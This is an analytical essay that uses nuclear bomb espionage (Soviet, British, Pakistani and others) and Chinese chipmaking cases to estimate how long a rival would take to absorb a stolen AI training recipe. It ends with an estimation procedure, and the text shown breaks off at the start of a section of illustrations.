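In June 1945, a spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists tested a close copy in August 1949. Estimates of the time spying saved them range from six months to about three years. Mansfield found that imitators took 70% as long as innovators on average, but the Soviet Union took slightly longer than the United States had. Much of the extra time went on finding uranium and building reactors, which is more like a shortage of chips than a shortage of skill. The nuclear cases are therefore a poor basis for estimating how long a well-resourced AI rival would take, but they are good evidence of what engineers can and can't do with someone else's design.

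An atomic bomb needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The material is either plutonium, which is made in a nuclear reactor, or uranium enriched in the rare isotope uranium-235. In the simplest design, a gun fires one piece of uranium into another to start the reaction. Plutonium needs a harder design called implosion, in which a shell of shaped explosives squeezes the core from all sides at once.

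### The Soviet Union

The first important document to reach Moscow was the report of Britain's MAUD Committee, which arrived in October 1941 and concluded that a bomb was feasible with about 25 pounds of enriched uranium. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), the historian says nobody acted on it because the German army was advancing on Moscow and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, didn't see the report until about a year later. War and distrust caused that delay, not missing skill. The project stayed small until the Americans bombed Hiroshima.

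The most valuable reports came from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. Ted Hall, another physicist there, also passed on the bomb's design. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of what the spying might imply for AI, puts the total at about 10,000 pages of technical material. In August 1945 the American government also published the Smyth Report, a general account of how it had made the bomb.

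Some of the most useful information was about what not to try. Los Alamos planned to use a gun design for plutonium until the spring of 1944, when it found that plutonium from reactors would start the chain reaction too early. Kurchatov knew this from the stolen reports, so his team could go straight to implosion. The information also made it less risky to put plutonium ahead of uranium enrichment.

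The design still left much to work out. Yuli Khariton, who led the bomb's design, first asked for 70 people and eventually needed many times that number. According to him, Soviet scientists "had to do all the same calculations and experiments". Distrust was part of the reason. In a 1995 review of Holloway's work for The New York Review of Books, the physicist Rudolf Peierls notes that Khariton's team checked everything because it couldn't be sure that Fuchs's description was reliable. The scientists had good reason to be careful, since Beria had a list of project leaders to arrest if the test failed.

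Other work required skills that the documents didn't supply. Chemical engineers had to learn to cast large blocks of explosive without flaws and make them detonate evenly. The scientists also had too little production experience, so in 1948 the project brought in a senior mechanical engineer to run production.

Materials were an even larger problem. In August 1945, the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough uranium. Khariton and a colleague found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which Kurchatov thought saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, also said that getting the reactors, graphite and uranium was the formidable part of the Soviet task. By 1951 the programme involved more than 600,000 people. About half were looking for uranium or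 mining it, a third were in construction, and only about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants that made fissile material.

The Soviet Union started its experimental reactor in December 1946 and its first production reactor in June 1948. It couldn't have built a plutonium bomb before then, so a lack of skill in designing the bomb can't have delayed the test by more than the 14 months that followed. The Soviets also needed some of that time to make and extract the plutonium.

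But inexperience may have slowed the design team by far more than 14 months without delaying the programme by as much, because the team could work on the bomb while others built the reactors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that fissile material takes 40 months to produce, an experienced team needs 12 months to master the design, and an inexperienced team needs 36. Both teams would have a bomb after about 40 months, so the 24-month difference in skill would not affect the programme's total length.

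People have estimated the value of the spying in several ways:

- In November 1950, Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs had saved the Soviet Union between one and two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*.
- The Federation of American Scientists (1994) reported estimates that Western spies together had saved about two years.
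- History Today's *Catching Fuchs* gives a more recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone.
- Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on Holloway's book of the same name, puts a Soviet bomb without intelligence in 1951 or 1952, which is 16 to 40 months later than the actual test.

These are all judgements about what would have happened without the transferred information, and some of the people best placed to judge had a stake in the answer. In the 1990s, former Soviet intelligence officers claimed that the Soviet bomb succeeded because of their information. The scientists were furious and published the secret record. They agreed that the intelligence had kept them from pursuing wrong approaches, but said they still had to solve many problems themselves.

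The Soviet absorption time was 50 months, counting from Fuchs's report in June 1945. Adding the estimated savings from spying gives a rediscovery time of 56 to 90 months, so spying saved between about a tenth and just under half of that time. These figures leave out whatever the Soviet Union gained from the Smyth Report and from knowing that the bomb worked, because it would have had both without spies.

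Soviet scientists had to develop the hydrogen bomb without a reliable stolen design. Fuchs had reported on one early meeting about it, but the ideas discussed there turned out to be misleading. The Soviet Union still tested a weapon similar to the American design in November 1955, three years after the first American thermonuclear test. Matching the atomic bomb had taken four years, even with a full description of it. By 1955 the Soviet Union had reactors, supplies and people who had built bombs before, which apparently made up for the lack of a stolen design.

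### Britain

Britain, by contrast, had few documents but more than 20 scientists who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, some in central roles. A new American law ended the collaboration in 1946, and the scientists' written records stayed in the United States. Britain began its own project in 1947 and tested a bomb in October 1952.

The returning scientists wrote a manual from memory. They could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked. They hoped to copy it without repeating the American research. Fuchs was especially helpful because his spying had given him an outstanding memory of the work and he had secretly taken papers with him.

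The best account of what the team still lacked is a 1995 article by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). Nobody in the British group had worked on every part of the bomb. They knew some tricks for handling plutonium, but not how to make a crucible that molten plutonium wouldn't corrode. They had to repeat experiments because the detailed results were still in America. Even in explosives, where they felt confident, the castings shrank unevenly, and the team finally filled the gaps with adhesive tape. Britain's first postwar plan was for an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people. By early 1952, the programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them were working on the weapon.

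Britain chose to take on some of the work. The Americans had assembled their bomb on the ground, but the British thought taking off with a complete weapon was too dangerous and wanted to finish the assembly in flight. They therefore changed the core of the design in September 1950 and again in 1951. The second change made the bomb more sensitive to flaws in the explosion, so the uneven castings became a greater concern. An AI company that adapts a stolen recipe to its own chips could create extra work for itself in the same way.

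Britain took five years with experienced people, and the Soviet Union took four with documents. This doesn't show that documents are worth more, because the Soviet project had much higher priority. Stalin told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked, while officials elsewhere in the British government were reluctant to release skilled staff, and Britain had less to spend on fissile material. France also took about five years, from 1955 to 1960, without an American design or anyone who had worked on designing one. It started later, when more information was public, but its speed is a reason to doubt that Britain's inside experience saved several years.

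### Pakistan, Iran and Libya

The information that later programmes obtained was mostly about making fissile material. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast to separate the lighter uranium-235 from the rest. Each machine separates only a little, so a plant links many of them into cascades and keeps them spinning for months. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) calls making fissile material the hardest step towards a bomb, and traces the spread of centrifuges from the Netherlands to Pakistan and then to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

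The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) describes how Pakistan's centrifuges used technology that the engineer A. Q. Khan had stolen. American officials have also said that China gave Pakistan the design of a bomb it had tested in 1966. Pakistan seems to have had written help with both enriching uranium and designing the weapon, but it still needed several years to master implosion. One American official compared this to baking, where a beginner's first cake can fail even with a cookbook.

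Iran bought centrifuges from Pakistan through the black market in the late 1980s, according to the Washington Institute. For decades it relied mainly on its original model, the IR-1. Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* reports that the more advanced machines enriching uranium at Iran's declared sites did not outnumber the IR-1s until early 2025. By then Iran could improve on the design it had bought. Those decades don't show how long Iran needed to absorb the technology, because sanctions and negotiated limits also held the programme back, and a government may want the ability to make a bomb without deciding to build one.

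Libya gave up its programme in 2003 without producing a weapon. Libya may never have had a capable team, so its failure can't show how long one would have taken.

| Programme | What arrived | What was still missing | Time to a bomb | Estimated time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Two accounts of the plutonium bomb, and about 10,000 pages in all | Uranium, reactors, experience with explosive castings | 4 years from the design's arrival | 6 months to about 3 years |
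| Britain | More than 20 people from Los Alamos and a manual written from memory | Plutonium metallurgy, experimental results, spare resources | 5 years from 1947 | Unknown |
| Pakistan | Stolen centrifuge technology and, reportedly, a Chinese bomb design | Practice with implosion | 18 years from 1972 | Unknown |
| Iran | Centrifuges from Pakistan | Experience in designing and making better machines | None after 26 years, by 2011 | Unknown |
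| Libya | Centrifuge technology from Pakistan | An organisation able to run the research | Abandoned after 33 years | Unknown |

The times for the last three programmes come from a chart by the political scientist Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012). They start when each government decided to pursue a bomb, not when it received the information. Libya's 33 years begin in 1970, before Pakistan had a nuclear weapons project to learn from.

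### Whether missing skill caused the delays

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that designing a bomb depends on tacit skill, which people could lose. If nobody designed or tested a weapon for about two generations, the people with the skill would die without passing it on. Their successors would have the diagrams but would partly have to reinvent the bomb. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) treats the erosion of this skill as one way to make disarmament harder to reverse.

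Part of their evidence is that the first designers badly underestimated the job. In May 1942, Robert Oppenheimer thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later, Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of the unexpected work was practical engineering, although some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium there.

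MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers told them that even the best computer models only approximate a real explosion, and that learning to judge the difference takes years of testing weapons beside experienced colleagues. Designers who wanted to keep testing had a reason to say this, but the minority who favoured a test ban didn't deny it, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their models.

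The early history of the American laboratory at Livermore comes closest to separating the effect of skill from that of materials. The laboratory opened in September 1952 with access to Los Alamos's diagrams and data and to the national supply of fissile material, but only a few of its staff had designed a bomb. Its first two bombs failed badly in 1953, and one was too weak to destroy its test tower. Its first hydrogen bomb produced less than a tenth of the expected energy. The laboratory had its first success in March 1955, 30 months after opening.

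However, Livermore had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos, and its first two bombs used a new material, uranium hydride. Its 30 months are therefore better evidence of how long inexperienced people take to develop a new design than of how long they take to reproduce an existing one. For an AI thief, developing the next model would be a closer equivalent than reproducing the stolen one.

Iraq had money, a large technical workforce, computer programs relevant to weapons and many of the right machines, including furnaces for casting uranium and a press for making explosive lenses. By 1991, more than 15 years after the programme began, it had produced at least five bomb designs but had not settled on one. MacKenzie and Spinardi blame a lack of skilled people. But Israel had bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, forcing Iraq to rely on enriching uranium, and it never did so on the necessary scale.

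R. Scott Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) presents the best evidence that skill is a smaller barrier. Kemp argues that nearly any state could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or specially controlled equipment. Peter Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, reports that 13 of the 20 states Kemp studied built one without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) puts the count at 14 of 21 programmes. Kemp's account for the National Security Archive describes an American team of no more than 15 people that succeeded within 15 months.

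Much of the necessary information was public, so many of these teams could start with something like a written recipe. Their success contrasts with Collins's laser study, in which nobody he interviewed had succeeded from written sources alone. Timing may partly explain the difference. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says that the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary engineering and manufacturing tools surpassed what a centrifuge required. Better tools may be lowering the skill barrier in AI training in the same way, though the newest methods would be the last to benefit.

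Kemp's evidence contradicts MacKenzie and Spinardi's less directly than it seems to, because building a basic centrifuge is a different task from designing a bomb, and making a few machines work is easier than running a large plant. Similarly, a company can have engineers who train small models well but can't keep 100,000 chips busy. Kemp also accepts that export controls can slow a programme by forcing its engineers to solve problems that a supplier would have solved.

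Hymans argues that something other than a lack of knowledge slowed the later programmes, because bomb projects took longer even as knowledge spread. All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by the time he wrote, and those took about 17 years on average. Most of the later countries had already run a research reactor, so they started with more nuclear experience than the first three nuclear powers had.

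Hymans blames political leaders who undermine their scientists' professionalism, which he thinks is most likely in countries with weak state institutions. Large technical projects need careful, motivated people, and a leader who interferes can unintentionally destroy that care and motivation. In *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, a review of Hymans's book, Hibbs (2013) agrees that organisation and management will probably be decisive. Kemp also thinks Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because of their internal institutions.

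The Soviet Union fits this theory poorly, since its scientists worked among informers and under threat of arrest but finished in four years. Perhaps they finished so quickly because Kurchatov kept control of scientific decisions. The dates are also uncertain. Hymans acknowledges that all such lists are unreliable, and his chart gives South Africa five years, while MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates give eight. But errors of this size can't easily explain a twofold difference in length between early and late programmes.

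Bad management and missing skill can also be hard to tell apart. Iraq's shortage of skilled people might have caused its trouble or resulted from how its leaders treated them. xAI's loss of most of its founders is ambiguous in the same way. A well-resourced rival has able engineers by definition, but it may not manage them well. An estimate of the tacit delay should therefore not use Pakistan's 18 years or Libya's 33, which may mostly reflect management, politics and the difficulty of making fissile material.

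### Fissile material and computing power

Making fissile material is more like getting enough computing power than like learning to train a model. Both require large, expensive facilities, which a country or company can't get just by knowing the design of the final product. A well-resourced AI rival already has its chips, so most of the Soviet Union's four years have no equivalent in its absorption time. The comparison isn't exact, because running reactors and centrifuges takes skill as well as money. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that we can't tell from the historical record how many months it takes to design a bomb, because nearly every programme was making its fissile material at the same time.

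Good information can also make up for poor materials. The Western Allies had tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore, and the Soviet Union's low-quality ore made it slow and expensive to produce enough uranium-235 for a gun bomb. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* points out that the ore was still good enough for making plutonium, and that the stolen implosion design gave the Soviet Union a way to use that plutonium in a bomb. A stolen AI recipe that needs less computing would similarly help a rival with too few chips.

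Soviet designers could learn while they waited for plutonium, so much of that learning didn't delay the bomb. An AI rival that has its chips from the start has no such wait, so any time its engineers spend learning delays the result. But having the chips also shortens the learning, because from the first day the engineers can practise with small training runs and check whether the stolen code works. Khariton's team could test explosives, but it couldn't set off a small plutonium bomb to check Fuchs's information.

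A weapons programme also has a fixed goal. The bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1949 was about as powerful as the 1945 American bomb it copied, and it ended the American monopoly even though the Americans had since improved their own weapons. Fuchs's report was therefore still useful after four years. Few AI recipes would stay useful that long, because newer methods need much less computing. At Ho's estimate of tenfold improvement a year, a recipe that takes four years to absorb would need 10,000 times as much computing as the newest methods to reach the same capability.

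## Chinese chipmaking: recruited engineers and a lasting lag

Chinese chipmakers have hired hundreds of engineers from the companies they are trying to catch up with, and one chipmaker allegedly obtained a nearly complete manufacturing recipe. Even so, they started mass-producing recent kinds of chip four to seven years after the leaders. These cases resemble AI training more than the bomb programmes do, because the leaders keep improving while the followers learn. But export controls have kept the most advanced machines out of China, so missing skill accounts for only part of the lag.

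### Why yield measures skill

Chipmakers start with a blank silicon disc called a wafer. Machines coat it with a thin layer, project a pattern onto it with light, etch away what isn't needed and clean the surface, then repeat this for the next layer. Samsung's recipe for one kind of memory chip has about 620 steps and covers the equipment, materials and methods, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*. The steps depend on one another. If one layer is slightly too thick, the next pattern may be out of focus, and nobody may notice until they test the finished chip. An engineer who corrects the thickness may then have to adjust several later steps.

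Yield is the share of finished chips that work. A simple model shows why it takes so long to raise. Suppose a recipe has 600 steps and each one ruins one chip in a thousand:

yield = 0.999^600 ≈ 55%

A factory can therefore carry out every step almost perfectly and still throw away nearly half its chips. Halving the faults at each step would raise the yield to 74%, while five times as many faults would lower it to 5%. Real faults aren't spread so evenly. Engineers raise the yield largely by tracing faults one at a time, so the yield is a good measure of accumulated skill.

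Yield also depends on equipment. A company without the best machines may need extra steps to draw the same pattern. With 700 steps instead of 600, the yield in the example falls from 55% to 50%, even though the engineers are just as careful.

### SMIC and Liang Mong-song

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's leading contract chipmaker. Its main model is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips for Nvidia and Apple. TSMC sued SMIC twice in the 2000s over trade secrets, and both cases ended in settlements. Whatever SMIC had learned from TSMC by then, it didn't catch up. In 2017 it was still working from the 28-nanometre generation, which TSMC had put into production in 2011. (These figures are names for generations of technology, not measurements, and smaller numbers are newer.)

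In November 2017, SMIC made Liang Mong-song its co-chief executive. Liang had been a senior developer at TSMC, then helped Samsung jump from 28 to 14 nanometres. *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted* reports that he brought about 200 engineers with him from Samsung. TSMC had sued him over his move to Samsung. The court barred him from working there until 2016, but TSMC failed to convince it that he had actively leaked secrets.

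Liang threatened to resign in December 2020 because the board had appointed a senior colleague without telling him. In his letter, which Zafar reprints in translation, he wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had completed five generations of technology, from 28 to 7 nanometres, in about three years. He thought an average company would need more than ten years. He was asking the board to recognise his work, so he had a reason to exaggerate. But TSMC took about six and a half years to get from 28 to 7 nanometres, so SMIC was fast even compared with TSMC.

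Getting the new process into production took longer. SMIC planned to start making small batches in April 2021 to find problems before full production. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, say that their firm, SemiAnalysis, reported the first shipments of 7-nanometre chips about a year later, in 2022. In late 2023, Huawei put a processor made with the second version of SMIC's technology into a phone. TSMC had begun mass production at 7 nanometres in 2018.

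SMIC's third version, N+3, went into Huawei's Kirin 9030 processor in late 2025. Ahmad and Wagner took one of the processors apart and estimated that N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, a process from 2020. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found N+3 well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, but a TechInsights analyst expected "significant yield challenges" (reported by Tom's Hardware). Huawei says it has shipped over 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023 (Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026)), so the yields are evidently good enough for large-scale production.

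Huawei is also trying to reduce its dependence on smaller transistors. In September 2026 it launched the Kirin 9050 Pro, which stacks logic circuits in layers (Li and Ma, 2026, *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip*). Stacking fits more transistors into the same area but doesn't make each layer more advanced.

### CXMT and Samsung's recipe

DRAM is the working memory in computers and phones. Samsung was the first company to mass-produce it with a 10-nanometre-class process, in February 2016, after five years of research and a 1.6 trillion won investment (Shaik, 2025, *Ten ex-Samsung employees arrested for leaking 10nm-class memory tech to China*). ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), now China's largest DRAM maker, started up four months later.

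South Korean prosecutors allege that CXMT had a written plan, called Project Hefei, to obtain Samsung's process. According to leaked court documents cited by Tom's Hardware, CXMT planned to get the recipe by September 2016, hire key Samsung engineers by October, finish development in July 2017 and make 10,000 wafers a month by August 2018.

CXMT's first attempt at a recipe, in August 2016, relied on its engineers' collective memory. A former Samsung manager who had moved to CXMT says the result was poor, as 채 (2026) reports in *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (in Korean). Investigators found that another Samsung engineer filled 12 notebook pages with process details in September 2016. After that engineer joined CXMT, the company quickly completed a 615-step recipe and hardly changed the order of the steps afterwards. In 2018 it spent 1.5 trillion won on all the equipment for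 a production line at once. The manager testified that nobody would take that risk without a recipe certain to work, and was therefore sure the recipe was Samsung's.

The manager gave this account in September 2026 while appealing a seven-year sentence, so he had a reason to cooperate with the court. Most of the other defendants say they didn't know of any stolen recipe and that the former Samsung engineers worked out the process from their own experience. But investigators found photographs of Samsung's recipe on a server in 2022.

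If the manager is right, the engineers had the skill but lacked the written details, and twelve pages of notes apparently helped CXMT more than the combined memories of people who had done the work. Britain's bomb designers similarly lacked their records when they came home from Los Alamos.

Even so, CXMT didn't begin mass production at 18 nanometres until 2023, according to prosecutors cited in DIGITIMES. That was about seven years after Samsung did, and about seven years after CXMT allegedly got the recipe. Samsung had taken five years to develop the process from scratch. The prosecutors argue that the leak spared CXMT much of the usual trial and error (TechSpot). If so, the remaining work still took years. But mass production is a late milestone, and CXMT was presumably making chips in smaller numbers well before 2023. It also had to build a factory and a company, which Samsung already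 had.

CXMT has since moved to newer memory. Ahmad and Wagner found its chips in a Huawei phone and judged them to be about one generation behind chips that Samsung has shipped in volume since 2022. CXMT was therefore more than three years behind in late 2025.

The gap in yield is clearest in high-bandwidth memory, which stacks several layers of DRAM and supplies data to AI chips. *中 CXMT, 4F² 시제품 검증…'세계 최초 양산'은 미지수* (권, 2026, in Korean) cites a Reuters report from October 2026 that CXMT's yield for HBM3E, one type of this memory, was 20% to 30%, against about 70% for the South Korean company SK Hynix. If a stack has eight layers and any bad layer ruins it, a 70% yield means that about 4% of layers fail, and a 25% yield means that about 16% do. CXMT's engineers would have to eliminate about three-quarters of these failures to match SK Hynix's yield, and SK Hynix is already supplying the next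 generation, HBM4.

A company can build a frontier prototype long before it can mass-produce the design. CXMT announced at the end of October that it had validated a prototype of 4F², a design that shrinks each memory cell by about a third. No company has yet mass-produced it. CXMT planned to send samples of a server product to customers by the end of 2026, but did not give a yield or a date for mass production. Jie (2026), in *China's CXMT pushes into next-gen DRAM, but can it compete on cost?*, questions whether CXMT can make the new memory cheaply enough.

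### The prototype lithography machine

Lithography machines project the circuit pattern onto the wafer. The most advanced ones use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can print finer lines than the deep-ultraviolet light of older machines. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it has never sold one to a customer in China.

A team of former ASML engineers completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025 for a Chinese government project in Shenzhen, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). The machine produced EUV light, but by December 2025 it hadn't made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

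ASML took 18 years to get from its first EUV prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. If China does it in three to five years, it will have taken less than a third as long. This comparison overstates China's speed, because making a few working chips on a prototype is much easier than building a machine that chipmakers will buy. But the Chinese engineers have the advantage of knowing that the method works, and they have parts salvaged from older ASML machines.

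The Chinese project also has ASML veterans who have done this work before. Reuters' sources said that copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without them. But the veterans couldn't supply the skill of making the mirrors, which ASML buys from the German company Carl Zeiss, and the prototype trails ASML's machines largely because it lacks comparable optics. A single mirror takes months to make, so correcting a mistake also takes months. An AI lab's former employees may similarly not know how to make the things the lab buys from suppliers.

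Ahmad and Wagner report that Chinese chipmakers were still working without EUV in June 2026. They suggest that some use of EUV is one way Huawei might achieve the large jump in transistor density that its published plans include for 2031.

### Missing machines and missing skill

The table compares when the leaders and the Chinese companies started production. The observed lags include the effects of late starts and shortages of money as well as missing skill.

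| Technology | Leader | Chinese company | Observed lag | Did the leader use EUV? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-nanometre-class logic | TSMC, 2015 | SMIC, 2019 | About 4 years | No |
| 7-nanometre-class logic | TSMC, 2018 | SMIC, by 2022 | About 4 years | No |
| Logic as dense as TSMC's N6 | TSMC, 2020 | SMIC, late 2025 | About 5 years | Yes |
| 5-nanometre-class logic | TSMC, 2020 | None by June 2026 | About 6 years and growing | Yes |
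| 18-nanometre DRAM | Samsung, 2016 | CXMT, 2023 | About 7 years | No |

SMIC's lag at 7 nanometres can't be due to the lack of EUV machines, since TSMC's original 7-nanometre process didn't use them either. The lack began to matter at the next generation, 5 nanometres. Liang wrote in 2020 that SMIC could start full development there only when an EUV machine arrived. The American government had begun pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block sales of EUV machines to China, and in 2022 it introduced much broader controls that also covered some older machines. SMIC's lag then grew by a year or two.

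The teardown of the Kirin 9030 shows how SMIC manages without EUV. The chip's finest wires are 32.5 nanometres apart, too close for an older machine to draw directly. SMIC therefore appears to draw a coarser pattern, coat the sides of each line to make two lines from one, then repeat this to make four. Each extra step adds to the cost and the risk of ruining the chip, and TSMC needs only one doubling for the equivalent layer of N6.

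SMIC may also have slowed down because its recruits were running out of relevant experience. People who left Samsung in 2017 knew how it had solved the problems of earlier generations, but they left before it had solved those of 5 nanometres. Their experience ran out at about the same time as the controls began to restrict SMIC, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed to the slowdown.

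The chip itself is some evidence that skill was the smaller problem. Current flows through thin ridges of silicon called fins, which work best when they are tall, narrow and square at the top, but are hard to make that way. Ahmad and Wagner measured SMIC's fins as taller, narrower and less rounded than those on TSMC's N6. They examined only a few places on each chip, and the shape of the fins doesn't show how many chips the factory threw away. Still, the result is hard to explain if the team merely lacked ability, and fits better with a capable team whose machines force it to use a longer process.

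Memory chips are a better test of the effect of skill, because missing machines explain little of CXMT's seven-year lag. Samsung began making 18-nanometre DRAM three years before the first commercial EUV chips, so CXMT didn't need EUV to copy it, and the broad American controls came only in the last year or so of the lag. The rest of the lag reflects a mixture of learning, construction, money and demand. CXMT took longer than SMIC despite allegedly having the recipe. SMIC was already running factories when Liang arrived, while CXMT had to set up its first one, so a working organisation may have helped more than the recipe.

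The controls make CXMT's recent yields harder to interpret. Chinese companies have trouble buying advanced memory abroad, and industry observers cited by 권 think this is why CXMT is going ahead with HBM3E despite such a low yield. A company facing foreign competition might have waited until more of its stacks worked, so the 20% to 30% yield may reflect an earlier start to production as well as less skill.

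### TSMC's factory in Arizona

TSMC's factory in Phoenix, Arizona, shows how quickly a company can move a chip process when it also sends its people. TSMC announced the project in 2020. It had trouble finding enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and postponed full production from 2024 to 2025. Rest of World reported that the company moved hundreds of Taiwanese workers and their families to Arizona.

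TSMC's Arizona factory started production of its first test wafers in April 2024. By late October, its yield was about four percentage points higher than at comparable factories in Taiwan, according to *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan's in win for U.S. push* (Hawkins, 2024). The factory therefore took no more than about six months to match Taiwan. The yield figure comes from a participant in a webinar given by the head of TSMC's American division, while the company was waiting for $6.6 billion in government grants. In its 2024 annual report, TSMC more cautiously described the yields as comparable to Taiwan's. It also said mass production began in the last quarter of 2024, so the factory made up its delay.

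The six months don't include about four years of planning, construction and installation. TSMC also knew the process well, having made chips of that family in Taiwan since 2020. Arizona is therefore a good example of the experienced team in the formula for tacit delay, since people who knew the process were using it in a new place with the right machines. They still lost time when they couldn't find enough skilled staff locally.

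TSMC's second Arizona factory allows a rough comparison with CXMT. TSMC planned to install equipment there in the last quarter of 2026 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*) and to reach mass production seven to 14 months later, in the second half of 2027 (GeekRadar, 2026, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*). CXMT took about five years from ordering its equipment to mass production. If delivery took a year, CXMT needed about three years more than TSMC expects to need between installation and mass production.

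Those three years are a better estimate of the delay from unwritten skill than the seven-year lag, but probably still an overestimate. TSMC could miss its target date. CXMT was making a different product, may have had less money to expand with, and came under new export controls before it finished. But it had recruits from Samsung throughout, and might have taken longer without them.

### What carries over to AI training

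A lack of skill delays chipmakers by years partly because each experiment is slow. A wafer goes through its steps in order, so an engineer who changes an early step has to wait to see whether the finished chips work. If there are 600 steps and they take an average of four hours each, the wait is 100 days. If an inexperienced team needs 12 rounds of trial and correction, and each round depends on the one before, the work will take more than three years.

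An AI team that can run each trial in two weeks would finish the same 12 rounds in under six months. Some faults may appear only at full scale, though, and if two of the rounds each need a three-month training run, the total rises to between 10 and 11 months. These numbers are invented, and real chip engineers lose less time because they test wafers partway through and start new ones while they wait. But they illustrate how the same amount of inexperience could delay a chipmaker by years and an AI lab by months.

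SMIC's engineers knew they needed an EUV machine to make 5-nanometre chips, but they couldn't buy one. Once a rival has its chips, AI training requires no comparable machine. Low yields at SMIC and CXMT make AI chips scarcer in China, but an estimate of the delay should count that as a shortage of compute, not of training skill.

A chipmaker also has to keep succeeding, whereas an AI lab needs only one good model, which it can then copy for almost nothing. A memory company with a 25% yield throws away three-quarters of what it makes for as long as the problem lasts. An AI lab whose training runs succeed 25% of the time needs four runs on average. If it does them one after another and each takes three months, that is a year, compared with a little over four months for a lab that succeeds 70% of the time. If it has enough chips to do four runs at once, and their outcomes are independent, it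 has a 68% chance of at least one success in the first three months. In practice the outcomes would not be fully independent, because a team that misunderstands the recipe may make the same mistake in every run. An unskilled chipmaker doesn't get the same benefit from extra factories.

The Chinese chip companies, like xAI and Meta, recruited people from the leading companies, so their lags don't show how long a rival would take with documents alone. Another way to get at unwritten skill is to record people as they work. In Shenzhen, about 100 recent graduates take apart lithography machines and reassemble the parts while a camera films each desk to record how they do it. An AI lab's logs can preserve much the same kind of record.

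## Working out a range for a particular rival

An analyst can estimate a particular rival's delay by breaking it into parts and estimating each one. Meta's ten months and CXMT's seven years don't transfer to another rival, because each depended on that company's chips, staff and starting point. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues chose not to quantify the effect of a theft, and there is no measured case to calibrate against, so all the results below are illustrations based on invented inputs.

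### The procedure

1. Fix the capability and the starting date. The capability should be a level on a scale that combines many tests, such as the one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), plus a few hard private tests. Pretraining loss alone won't do because, as Kaplan points out, it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. The clock starts on the day the rival has usable copies of the files.
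2. List what the rival holds. A recipe can exist as code, as documents and as its developers' knowledge, and a rival may have only one or two of these. The list should also cover data, experienced staff and the chips the rival can spare for this job. Epoch AI estimates computing use for five large American developers, so the figure for a rival elsewhere will be rougher.
3. Estimate how long an experienced team would need with the rival's chips, including its usual share of mishaps.
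4. Add a range for the tacit delay.
5. Compare the total with rediscovery time. A rival can always ignore a stolen recipe, so if following it would take longer than doing without it, the shorter time applies.
6. Check the answer against outside cases, and look for a specific reason if it falls well outside them.

Steps 3 and 4 need two formulas:

experienced team's time = setting up + staff work + leader's computing time × (leader's chips on the job ÷ rival's chips on the job)

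tacit delay = extra staff work + share of computing wasted × rival's computing time

"Wasted" means beyond what the experienced team would also have wasted.

Adding up all the low ends and all the high ends gives too wide a range, because everything is unlikely to go well or badly at once. Epoch AI estimated the longest worthwhile training run by drawing the uncertain inputs at random many times and looking at the spread of the answers. A reasonable shortcut by hand is to square the distance from each part's central value to its high end, add the squares and take the square root. The result is the distance from the total's central value to its high end, and the low end works the same way. The shortcut assumes that the parts vary independently. If a recipe is hard for everybody, the parts rise together and the true range is wider.

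### Three illustrations

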